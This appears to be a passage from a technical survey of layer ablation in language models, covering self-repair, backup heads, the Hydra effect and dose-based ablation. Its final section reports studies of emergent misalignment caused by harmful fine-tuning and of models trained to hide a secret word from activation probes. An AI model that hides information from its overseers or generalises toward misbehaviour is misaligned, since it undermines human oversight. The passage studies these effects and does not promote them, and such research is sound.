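Even without retraining, a behaviour that survives the deletion of a layer may still have relied on that layer in the intact model, because later layers may compensate for the missing one during the same run (self-repair). But the remaining weights are at least still the original ones.

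### The layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found individual layers that were essential to their models. They set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in four versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

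On GSM8K and on MATH500, a harder set of problems, the critical layers were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing them cut accuracy by 60 to 80%. The same layers were critical in nearly all the versions and at every level of difficulty. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10 to 30%.

The errors suggest that these layers are critical for arithmetic, a narrower role than the paper's description of them as critical for mathematical reasoning. One problem asks how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluent text, worked out the rate of 0.4 pages per minute and correctly decided to divide 120 by 0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300.

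To test arithmetic separately from reasoning, Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so the models could not write out intermediate steps. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in its code, so that layer isn't dedicated to arithmetic. The quality of news summaries dropped little unless the deletion damaged the model's text in general.

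The harm from deleting a critical layer may come from losing one sublayer or both. Nepal and colleagues found that deleting only the MLP of Llama's layer 18 did about as much harm as deleting the whole layer, while deleting its attention had little effect. In Qwen's layer 23, both sublayers contributed.

Later training may change this pattern modestly. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) also compared Llama 3.1 8B with a distilled version on GSM8K, and argue that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers. However, the distilled model was only slightly more robust in its deeper layers, and both models still lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy when the most important shallow and middle layers were removed.

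### The same questions, scored in two ways

Which layers look dispensable also depends on how the task is scored. Song and colleagues deleted layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, then tested the same deletions on the same MMLU questions under three scoring rules. Two of the rules are based only on comparing the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers, and under these only the earliest layers looked important. Under the third, the model writes text until it reaches an answer, and deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops in score.

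By contrast, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* concludes that the kind of problem matters more than the length of the answer. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly flat as layers were removed, even when it had to write out its reasoning before answering, but its accuracy on GSM8K declined with any amount of pruning. This model was much larger than those Song and colleagues tested, and the deleted blocks were chosen because they changed the residual stream very little, whereas Song and colleagues went through the layers systematically. The two results don't settle how much of the damage comes from generation itself.

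*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that whether a layer is redundant depends on the model and on the objective and data used to judge it. When these were fixed, elaborate and simple search methods tended to delete similar sets of layers, and the elaborate methods gained little.

### How much of their depth do language models use?

If so many layers are dispensable on some tests, deep models may be wasting much of their depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined this by looking inside the model after each deletion. They measured how much the deletion changes what later layers add. With h(l) for the residual stream in the intact model and h′(l) for the stream after skipping an earlier layer, the relative change in what layer l adds is

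‖[h(l+1) − h(l)] − [h′(l+1) − h′(l)]‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

In tests mostly using Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems, skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. These results use the largest change over all tokens and prompts. When a layer was skipped only at earlier tokens, most layers in the second half had almost no influence on later tokens.

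Although these late layers had little influence on their neighbours, skipping them affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping earlier layers did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model refines the current prediction through many largely independent adjustments, without producing intermediate results that other layers build on.

They also found no evidence that the models used more layers for harder problems. When they fitted linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same under-use of depth in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B, across different training types and tasks.

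Estimates of the share of layers in use vary widely. *Void in Language Models* (2025) classes layers as active or inactive while a model runs, based on changes in the length of the residual vector. On MMLU, about 30% of the layers in Qwen 2.5 7B counted as active, compared with a little over 70% in Mistral 7B. Skipping the inactive layers sometimes improved scores. But a layer can change the vector's direction without changing its length, so this measure may class a useful layer as inactive. MMLU's exam questions would also not reveal a layer that matters mainly for arithmetic.

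### Deleting every possible interval

Testing layers one at a time can't show how many consecutive layers a model can lose. Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, therefore tried deleting every possible run of consecutive layers from three vision models, which take several pictures of a scene and compute the camera positions and the scene's three-dimensional shape. A 48-layer model has 48 × 49 / 2 = 1,176 such runs, and a 36-layer model has 666. Two of the models had 48 layers and one had 36, which made 3,018 tests in total. They scored these on seven measures across indoor and outdoor scenes.

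A plot of the damage against the first and last deleted layers shows two regions where deletion does little harm. The larger region covers deletions early in the stack, including long ones. The smaller covers only short deletions near the end. Deletions that include the layers in between do much more harm. The pattern was similar in all three models and on all the measures.

Language models usually show the opposite, with fragile early layers and more redundancy in the middle and later ones. The two results aren't fully comparable, however, because Zhang and colleagues deleted layers only from the part of the model that combines the pictures. They left intact a separate image encoder, which had already processed each picture. The early layers they tested therefore receive well-developed features, whereas the first layer of a language model receives unprocessed token vectors.

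The study also tested deleting two intervals. After deleting one interval from the early region, the researchers mapped the damage from deleting a second. This map barely differed from the original, with correlations of at least 0.97. Within the safe regions, the damage from two deletions was therefore close to the sum of the separate damages. This let the researchers estimate the results of 213,052 possible deletions of one or two intervals in a 48-layer stack from 1,176 tests.

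Deleting several layers from a language model can do more damage than the effects of the individual deletions would predict. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) deleted layers 5, 13 and 15 from GPT-2 Medium and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Deleting each layer alone raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. If these effects had simply multiplied, deleting all three would have raised it by about 18%, but it rose by 22.3%. The layers may be partly redundant, so that each matters more when the others are missing, or each deletion may leave the model less able to tolerate the next. We can't tell which explanation is right from the total alone.

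### Replacing a layer or exchanging two

Garcia's main subject is what it means to call two layers equivalent, as the paper's first title, *Layer Equivalence Is Not a Property of Layers Alone*, suggests. Researchers use several tests of this, and each one measures something different:

| Test | What happens to layers i and j | What a small effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Layer i disappears | The other layers can manage without i |
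| Replacement | A copy of j takes the place of i, and j also stays where it was | j can do i's job |
| Interchange | i and j trade places | The order of i and j hardly matters |

For the last two tests, Garcia measures the KL divergence between the altered model's next-token probabilities and the original's, which is zero when they are identical. For replacement, he tests both i in place of j and j in place of i, and takes the worse of the two average results.

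Qwen3 8B had very different results on the interchange and replacement tests. Of 102 pairs of nearby layers, 18 scored below the 0.10 threshold for a small change when the two layers swapped places. No pair scored below it when one layer replaced the other, and the lowest score was 0.171. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, most adjacent layers passed both tests.

The difference between the tests appears to develop during training. In Pythia 1.4B, the average gap between the replacement and interchange scores of adjacent layers grew unsteadily, from 0.034 before training to 0.403 at the end.

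Garcia then used each score to choose layers to delete. Deleting three layers from Qwen3 8B raised perplexity by 10.2% with the interchange score and by 48.1% with the replacement score. In Llama 3.1 8B the two results were nearly the same, at 40.3% and 39.1%. The 10.2% figure for Qwen came from a version of the method that chose only from layers 15 to 21. When the deleted layers had to be spread out, perplexity rose by 15.3%, still far less than with the replacement score.

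Although interchange scores were better for choosing which layers to delete, interchange isn't necessarily the better measure of how dispensable a layer is. In a separate check across the Qwen pairs, replacement scores ranked the pairs more accurately overall, correlating more strongly with the damage from deleting a layer (0.78, against 0.62 for interchange).

Being able to interchange two layers also doesn't imply that either can be safely deleted, because both still run after the swap. Two layers that add independent and important adjustments could pass the interchange test easily, but deleting either would still do damage. The late layers that Csordás and colleagues describe may be of this kind. Garcia accepts that the link between interchange and safe deletion is empirical and not guaranteed.

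### Why whole-layer deletion has no useful isolation test

Every deletion here tests whether a model can work without some layers. The matching isolation test would keep only those layers, but we would learn very little from it.

The middle third of a language model, kept on its own, lacks the layers that prepare its input and the layers that turn its output into a prediction. Deleting only the first layer ruined every model that Lad and colleagues tested.

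The amount of deletion is also a problem. Isolating one third removes two thirds of the layers, and on MMLU even the Llama 2 models had fallen to chance by the time about 55% were gone. The early, middle and deep thirds would probably all score close to v(none), the score with every layer deleted. If so, the test could not distinguish a third that carries most of the behaviour from one that carries none of it.

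Keeping the first and last few layers on in every condition would help, as Sun, Pickett and colleagues did in their skipping tests. The test would then show whether a block is sufficient together with those outer layers, and the result could depend on how many of them are kept.

A better reference state is a complete, working model that lacks the behaviour, such as the same model before fine-tuning. The block under test then receives properly prepared input, and the layers after it can use its output. Such a reference is hard to find for abilities acquired in the original training, because before that training the model can't process language at all. The deletion studies show that Qwen needs layer 23 for arithmetic, but not how much of the arithmetic that layer could supply by itself.

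## Why does a behaviour survive when a block that carries it is removed?

A behaviour can survive an ablation even if the removed block contributed to it on every prompt. In transformers this happens in at least four ways. Other layers may already add the same information to the residual stream, so enough of it remains. A backup component may do little in the normal run and take over once the block is gone. The model's normalisation may scale up what remains. Components that had been counteracting the block may weaken when it is removed, which offsets part of the loss. An accuracy score can be the same in all four cases.

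### Telling the four apart

Just before the unembedding, a transformer uses LayerNorm, or the simpler RMSNorm, to divide the residual vector by a measure of its length. If we hold that divisor fixed, each component's output adds a fixed amount to a given token's logit, called the component's direct effect. The token's logit is the sum of all the components' direct effects, plus a constant.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between what an ablation should cost by this accounting and what it does cost:

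self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the removed component's direct effect. In the paper's example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The invented cases below all start with a right answer at 5 logits, of which the removed block supplies 2.

| Mechanism | Other contributions before | Other contributions after | New logit | Self-repair |
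|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | other layers 3 | other layers 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Backup | other layers 3, backup 0 | other layers 3, backup 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Rescaling | other layers 3 | other layers 3, enlarged by 20% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Weakened opposition | other layers 4.5, opponent −1.5 | other layers 4.5, opponent −0.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

If the best wrong answer has a logit of 2, the model answers correctly in every row. With shared information, there is no self-repair. The correct answer loses the full 2 logits and still wins because its lead was larger than that.

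An experimenter can tell these mechanisms apart by recording every component's direct effect before and after the ablation. A backup's effect starts near zero and rises, while an opponent's starts negative and moves towards zero. To confirm that a component carries the repair, the experimenter can freeze it by repeating the ablation while holding its output at the value from the intact run. If the component is a backup or an opponent, freezing it makes the ablation weaken the behaviour more. Freezing the normalisation divisor removes the repair that came from rescaling. Freezing a layer that shares the block's information has no effect, because the ablation didn't change that layer's output. The experimenter has to ablate the layer and the block together to see what the layer contributes.

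A component's direct effect includes only what it adds straight to the output. Two early layers might both write a fact that a later layer uses, and each could have a direct effect near zero. Their overlap would appear only when both layers are ablated together.

### A residual network as many parallel paths

The simplest account of survival needs no component to respond to the damage. It comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, the 2016 study by Veit and colleagues that deleted layers from image classifiers. Since every layer adds to the stream, a signal can pass through a layer or skip it. If three layers were linear, their combined effect would be the product

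(1 + f_2)(1 + f_1)(1 + f_0)

which multiplies out into eight terms, one for each choice of layers to pass through. Deleting the middle layer removes the four terms that contain f_1 and leaves the other four. In a plain network without the additions, there is one path, and deleting any layer cuts it.

A 32-layer model has 2^32 such paths, about 4.3 billion. Deleting one layer leaves half of them, and deleting ten leaves about one in a thousand. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the image study also found that the most effective paths were short and that layers often did not depend on one another. This explains why losing a layer need not break everything after it.

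Counting paths doesn't explain much about particular behaviours. It treats all paths alike, so it doesn't show why deleting a language model's first layer ruins the model, or why Qwen 2.5 7B needs layer 23 for arithmetic. The surviving paths may also carry nothing relevant to the behaviour. Real layers are not linear, so what the later layers add changes with their input.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured those later changes in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ran the study because, on most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It should be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct effect and should also disturb the layers after it.

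Their procedure had three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the direct effect of every attention and MLP sublayer on the logit of the model's top choice.
2. Run it again, replacing one attention sublayer's output at the last token with the output that the same sublayer produced on a different prompt. Repeat this with 15 different prompts, because single replacements gave noisy results.
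3. Record all the direct effects again and compare them with the first run.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed much more than before. The other attention sublayers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Several late MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the top token also lowered it less after the ablation.

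Over all the prompts, the two responses together were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. How much each contributed varied with depth. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in attention contributed more. At layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLPs that lowered the top token's logit less than they had before the ablation. This was also the layer where the size of the repair most closely tracked the size of the removed direct effect.

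Two toy circuits in the study show why the ablation score alone could not reveal this. In one, a second component subtracts whatever the first adds, so the output is always zero. In the other, the second component supplies the value only when the first doesn't. In both circuits, ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged.

These results provide little evidence about early blocks. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but this method measures how much of a layer's direct effect is restored, and early layers had almost no direct effect to restore.

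### Rescaling, and neurons that oppose less

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, rather than whole attention layers on factual prompts. They tested several families of models, using a million tokens for most of the smaller ones. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost no compensation, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain the compensation.

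Some of the repair appeared where no component could have produced it. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP of a layer run side by side, so nothing runs after a head in the last layer except the final normalisation. Ablating such heads still cost less than their direct effects. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

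Components that raise the same token's logit tend to push the vector in similar directions. Removing one therefore usually shortens the vector, which makes S′ smaller than S and enlarges every remaining contribution. Even a small change in S can offset much of the loss. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and we remove a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit gains 0.30 from the first term and loses 0.51 from the second, so it falls by only 0.21.

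The strength of this effect depends on what replaces the removed output. For one head in Pythia 160M, the remaining contributions grew on 91% of the selected tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on every token when it was zero. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

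Across many layers, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get this figure, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. Elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

A similar adjustment happens inside attention heads. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so lowering one raises the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) compares the effect of ablating two or three attention scores at once with the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone, and reports self-repair inside heads in five small models.

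The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda identified is similar to the weakening MLPs, but at the level of individual neurons. Suppose that an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to it, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. They call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for a large share of the compensation. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

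The strongest neurons were rarely the same across tokens. When one head in Pythia 160M was ablated, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out, so the few strong neurons are only part of what happens in the layer.

### Finding backups by removing the main component first

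If a backup does nothing in the intact model, then its activity, its gradient and its single ablation all look like those of a useless component. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score built only from these measurements can separate the two. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows:

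growth(u) = effect of ablating u without the primary set − effect of ablating u with it

One measure of an effect is the squared change in the logits, weighted by the probability that the intact model gave each token. This measure doesn't require knowing the right answer. It also works for groups of layers, such as the overlapping middle and deep groups in the earlier invented model.

Gong and colleagues tried the method on the name task in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads. On their prompts, the intact model preferred the right name by 2.57 logits. Removing all three name movers lowered this only to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the damage predicted from their separate effects.

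The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. Measuring effects after the removal, without subtracting the effects measured before it, gave 76%, so much of the improvement came from comparing the two states.

Two controls help rule out general damage and rescaling as explanations. The researchers first searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and change to the output. Removing these sets instead brought the ranking down to 40%, slightly worse than chance, so general damage does not expose the backups. The researchers then held the normalisation divisors at their values in the intact model. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the ranking improved to 98% because rescaling had mostly been adding noise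 from other heads.

To test whether the backup heads cause the recovery, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57 logits. Freezing the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, which suggests that some heads outside the original list also help compensate for the removal.

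However, the backups were already partly active in the intact model. Together they added 0.57 logits directly, about a third of the 1.68 they added after the removal. The repair therefore came partly from information that was already shared and partly from an increase in what the backups contributed.

The evidence is weaker outside this one circuit. Growth agreed with the repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 further tests with four kinds of attention heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads chosen by the method completed circuits for continuing repeated patterns better than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also did better than the next heads known to do the same job, which is a stronger comparison.

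### How far does an ablation push the model?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components already oppose or respond to the signal in the normal run, rather than switching into a repairing role when it is removed. In their view, an ablation only shows this relationship at one other point. They call a component with this opposing response a counterweight.

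To test this, they needed to vary the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. They gave four instruction-trained models pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the difference between the verdicts. For a given prompt, let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. Clamping the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose

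λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 its value no longer depends on whether the statement is true, and at λ = −1 it has the value it would normally have for the opposite statement.

Ordinary ablations don't control the dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. This pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement itself does, although the experimenter meant to remove the signal. For the false statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal.

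Replacing an activation with the dataset average can also produce a dose far from neutral. If the average is 4 and another pair has activations of 5 and 4.6, replacing 5 with the average gives a dose of −4, because the pair's two activations are so close together. In GPT-2 small, replacing a name mover with its average had a median effect close to the neutral dose, but 40% of the prompt pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for one of the two heads tested, and 8% did for the other.

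At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component supported the right verdict. Within the natural range they describe its contribution with a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later components tested, most of which were single neurons. It was negative for 52 components, the counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which pass on the core's signal. On the fitted line, one counterweight neuron in Qwen 2.5 7B contributes about −2.9 logits in the intact model, −1.8 when the core's signal is neutral, and −0.6 when the signal is fully reversed. Its contribution is against the right verdict throughout this range, but it shrinks as the core's signal weakens, so ablating the core would make the neuron look as if it were repairing the damage.

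The straight line predicted results at intermediate doses fairly well, accounting for 65 to 91% of their variation depending on the model. Smooth curves predicted them better, so the data don't show that the response is linear. They do favour a gradual response over a switch that stays off until the core fails.

The researchers then applied the method to the name task, varying two of the three name movers and measuring ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope. Other researchers had already found that it suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Five of the seven were documented backup heads, but their slopes were much smaller.

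### What the challenge leaves standing

A negative slope can describe a backup head as well as an opposing one. The slope is negative if a head contributes nothing in the intact model and becomes helpful as the name movers' signal fades, or if it helps a little and then helps more. Ahmad and colleagues' line therefore fits both kinds of head, but it is evidence against the idea that a backup detects a failure and turns on. Gong and colleagues' results are also evidence against that idea. As they removed more of the name movers, the backups' contribution grew step by step.

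Freezing the backups makes the damage worse, and this causal finding holds whether we describe their increase as recruitment or as the release of a relationship that was always there. Under either description, ablating a component alone can greatly understate what it contributes, as the earlier studies showed.

Rescaling is still a real effect of deletion. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it explained at most 4.5% of the changes they audited, but their experiments swapped in other values, which need not shorten the residual vector. They say that deletion tends to shorten it and that experimenters who delete components should control for this. The dose experiments support Rushing and Nanda's finding of anti-erasure neurons and show the same response at several strengths.

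The figures for how much a model repairs are less certain. The 70% in Chinchilla came from replacements taken from other prompts, and each replacement changed the removed signal by a different amount. The percentage therefore depends on both the model and the ablation, and choosing replacements differently could change it.

Tests of the dose argument have mainly used true-or-false verdicts at a single token. The components tested were also ones whose weights favour or suppress words about truth, which may have inflated the share of counterweights. The argument is even harder to apply to a block of layers. A dose is easy to define for one neuron, but a layer's output has thousands of numbers, and replacing them all could remove one signal, reverse a second and strengthen a third.

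### Work shared within a window of layers

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, Akhil P and Shaik, 2026) studied a behaviour that was spread over neighbouring layers. Laya, a 28-layer model, answers multiple-choice questions in which every option has a short name and a description. It computes each option's score from the vector at a marker token in front of that option. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name instead of the description on 66.9% of 320 questions.

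Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut the rate to 16.2%, a drop of 50.7 points. Blocking any single layer had a smaller effect, the largest being a drop of 41.2 points in layer 16.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the layers read the name redundantly, but the numbers also fit a simple sum of separate effects. Layer 17 lowered the rate by at least 5 points on its own, while layers 14 and 15 each lowered it by less than 5. If layer 17's effect was between 5 and 10 points, the separate effects could easily add up to about 50.7. If the layers were redundant, the separate effects would add up to clearly less than the joint effect, because the other layers would partly compensate for the loss of any one. The result does show that layer 16 accounted for most of the effect and its neighbours for some of the rest.

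A clearer case of redundancy in the same model lies between the names and the descriptions. With the names in their proper places, either one is nearly enough for the right answer. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy on all 951 questions:

| | Descriptions present | Descriptions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to names intact | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| Attention to names blocked in all layers | 86.3% | 12.7% |

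Removing either source alone lowers performance by at most 2.6 points, while removing both lowers it by 73.7. The markers receive information from both sources in roughly the same layers, so this redundancy is largely within one block. Ablating the whole block would therefore remove both routes.

Ablating a whole layer can also hide its role when its heads have opposing effects. When the researchers replaced the output of all 16 heads in a layer with averages, the model followed misplaced names noticeably less often for six of the layers, but not for layer 16, where blocking attention to the names had mattered most. Layer 16 contains strong heads that favour the name and strong heads that work against it, so ablating the entire layer probably removed both.

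### Why would training produce redundancy?

A trained model never loses a layer in normal use, so the ability to do without one looks like a waste of parameters. Self-repair can occur without dropout, though dropout could increase it in models trained that way. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too much on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suggested that their backup heads came from dropout, but the Chinchilla model showed the Hydra effect even though it was trained without dropout or any method that skips layers.

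McGrath and colleagues conjectured that if training updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates the loss will keep learning more smoothly. They called this natural dropout and had no direct evidence for it.

Rushing and Nanda prefer another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers can each improve the current guess at the next token, and several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest of these heads does it and leaves a signal in the residual stream that the job is done, so the later ones don't repeat it. Ablating the earliest head removes that signal, and a later head does the job instead.

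Rushing and Nanda partly tested the idea that a head's output marks a job as finished by adding heads' own outputs back into their inputs. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, as expected, but other heads contributed more. They also gave the backup heads in the name task the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, didn't seem to be repaired in their study, although Gong and colleagues later found some signs of repair.

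Counterweights may not need such an explanation. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of whichever token scores highest. Removing the name movers makes that top score smaller, so the head lowers it by less. Its response to an ablation would then be a side effect of what it does on every prompt. Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in the base versions of their four models, before instruction training, and often in the same neurons, so whatever produces the responses already operates during pretraining.

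## Which layers carry a behaviour that fine-tuning added?

Both tests can use the model's weights from before fine-tuning as a working reference, so keeping only one block's updates is as practical as removing them. In most experiments so far, the updates that matter most are between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model. There are clear exceptions in both early and late layers, and few of the studies ran both tests.

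### Keeping and omitting updates in RankLLaMA

Perlman and colleagues ran isolation tests (which they call "keep" tests) and ablation tests ("omit" tests) on RankLLaMA, the version of Llama 2 that ranks documents. They tested each of its 1,024 attention heads, each of its 32 layers, and windows of six consecutive layers, using Llama 2's attention weights as the reference state.

Changing one head rarely alters the order of the documents, so the tests on heads and single layers used a finer score, the margin between the model's score for the relevant document and its scores for the irrelevant ones. This margin averaged −0.2 in the base model and 8.8 in the fine-tuned one. The tests on windows of layers used the ranking score, NDCG, which fine-tuning had raised from 0.199 to 0.911.

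| Part tested | Score | Largest gains when kept | Largest losses when omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | Margin | Many heads in layers 10–18 and 25–32 | Many heads in layers 7–19 and 26–29 |
| Single layers | Margin | Layers 14 and 29 | Layers 14 and 29 |
| Six-layer windows | NDCG | Windows within layers 10–18 | Layers 13–18 |

Keeping only the attention updates in a window within layers 10 to 18 raised NDCG by more than 0.4, to about 0.6. This was over 56% of the full gain, achieved with less than a fifth of the attention updates. Omitting the updates in layers 13 to 18 lowered NDCG more than omitting those in any other window.

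Perlman and colleagues conclude that attention updates in layers 10 to 18 are sufficient to recover more than half of the gain and necessary to match the fully fine-tuned model. The claim of necessity is weaker than it sounds, because any part whose removal lowers the score at all is necessary to match the full score. The omit tests do show that leaving out this region lowers the score more than leaving out others of the same size.

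The MLP updates stayed on in every run, so the claim of sufficiency depends on how much they contribute on their own. If they alone brought NDCG to 0.5, a kept window that scored 0.6 would gain only 0.1 from its own attention updates, out of the 0.411 that all the attention updates add together. A run with the MLP updates on and every attention update off would measure the MLP updates' contribution.

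The single-layer results suggest that the MLP updates contribute a good deal. Keeping the attention updates of any one layer except 14 or 29 raised the margin by nearly the same amount. Thirty different layers are unlikely to contribute so evenly, and all of these runs included the full set of MLP updates. This doesn't affect comparisons between windows, because every window had the same MLP updates. The advantage of layers 10 to 18 must therefore come from attention.

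Perlman and colleagues also suggest that regions are redundant if keeping them helps but omitting them does little harm. The late layers are the obvious candidate, since keeping single heads in layers 25 to 32 helped, while the six-layer windows whose omission did harm were mostly in the first 20 layers. However, a fair comparison would need the same score for both tests, and the head tests used the margin while the window tests used NDCG. If the relevant document's lead shrinks from 8 points to 5, the margin falls sharply, but the ranking stays the same and so does NDCG. This may explain why layer 29 stands out in the single-layer tests but not in the window tests.

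The finding that the middle layers matter most is fairly robust. With windows of three or four layers, omitting updates hurt performance most in layers 6 to 18, and keeping them worked best in layers 9 to 18. Perlman and colleagues also tested a version of RankLLaMA trained separately for longer documents. Its critical region was roughly layers 7 to 16, and keeping only the attention updates there recovered over 70% of the gain. However, both versions have the same base model, and the main tests used only 50 queries with randomly chosen irrelevant documents, which are easier to reject than documents that are almost relevant.

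To see what the heads in this region had learned to attend to, they measured the share of each head's attention that fell on rare words before and after fine-tuning. They excluded the first token because it absorbs attention whatever the text is. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in later ones. Across six-layer windows, this change had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the gain from keeping a window and −0.89 with the effect of omitting it. Attention from the document to the query gave weaker correlations, of 0.71 and −0.68.

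It makes sense that a ranking model would learn to notice rare words, since older search formulas also give them extra weight. But neighbouring windows share five of their six layers, so there are far fewer independent observations than windows. The correlations also can't show that attention to rare words causes the better rankings, and Perlman and colleagues describe their account as correlational.

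### Removing adapters from a range of layers

Other studies have mostly removed updates without also testing them alone. One result reads like an ablation but may be an isolation test. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) study how fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In an online exchange with readers, they reported that removing the first and last 12 adapters from a model fine-tuned in all its layers reduced this misalignment by only about 25%.

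The model they were discussing has 48 layers. If they removed the adapters from both ends at once, as the wording suggests, 24 adapters remained, and the run isolated the middle half of the model, which kept about 75% of the misalignment. If they removed each end separately, 36 adapters remained each time, and the result shows only that most of the misalignment survives the loss of either end alone.

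Even under the first reading, we don't know whether the middle half is necessary. To test that, we would need to turn the middle adapters off and leave both ends on. If most of the misalignment remained in that run too, the middle and the ends would be largely redundant with each other.

Bersia and Gaintseva looked for the layers responsible for a learned failure. They fine-tuned some models to keep a secret word, such as "leaf", then trained other models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about the first models' activations. An oracle trained on the model that hid "leaf" was unusually bad at reporting "leaf". In one set of tests, such oracles named the secret word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model.

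The researchers removed the adapter from six layers at a time and measured the probability that the oracle gave to the secret word. The table shows this probability divided by the intact oracle's, so values above 1 mean that removing the adapter raised the probability. Each row gives the lowest and highest result among five oracles, one for each secret word.

| Layers without the adapter | Relative probability of the secret word |
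|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.00 |
| 6–11 | 0.54–0.69 |
| 12–17 | 1.17–2.71 |
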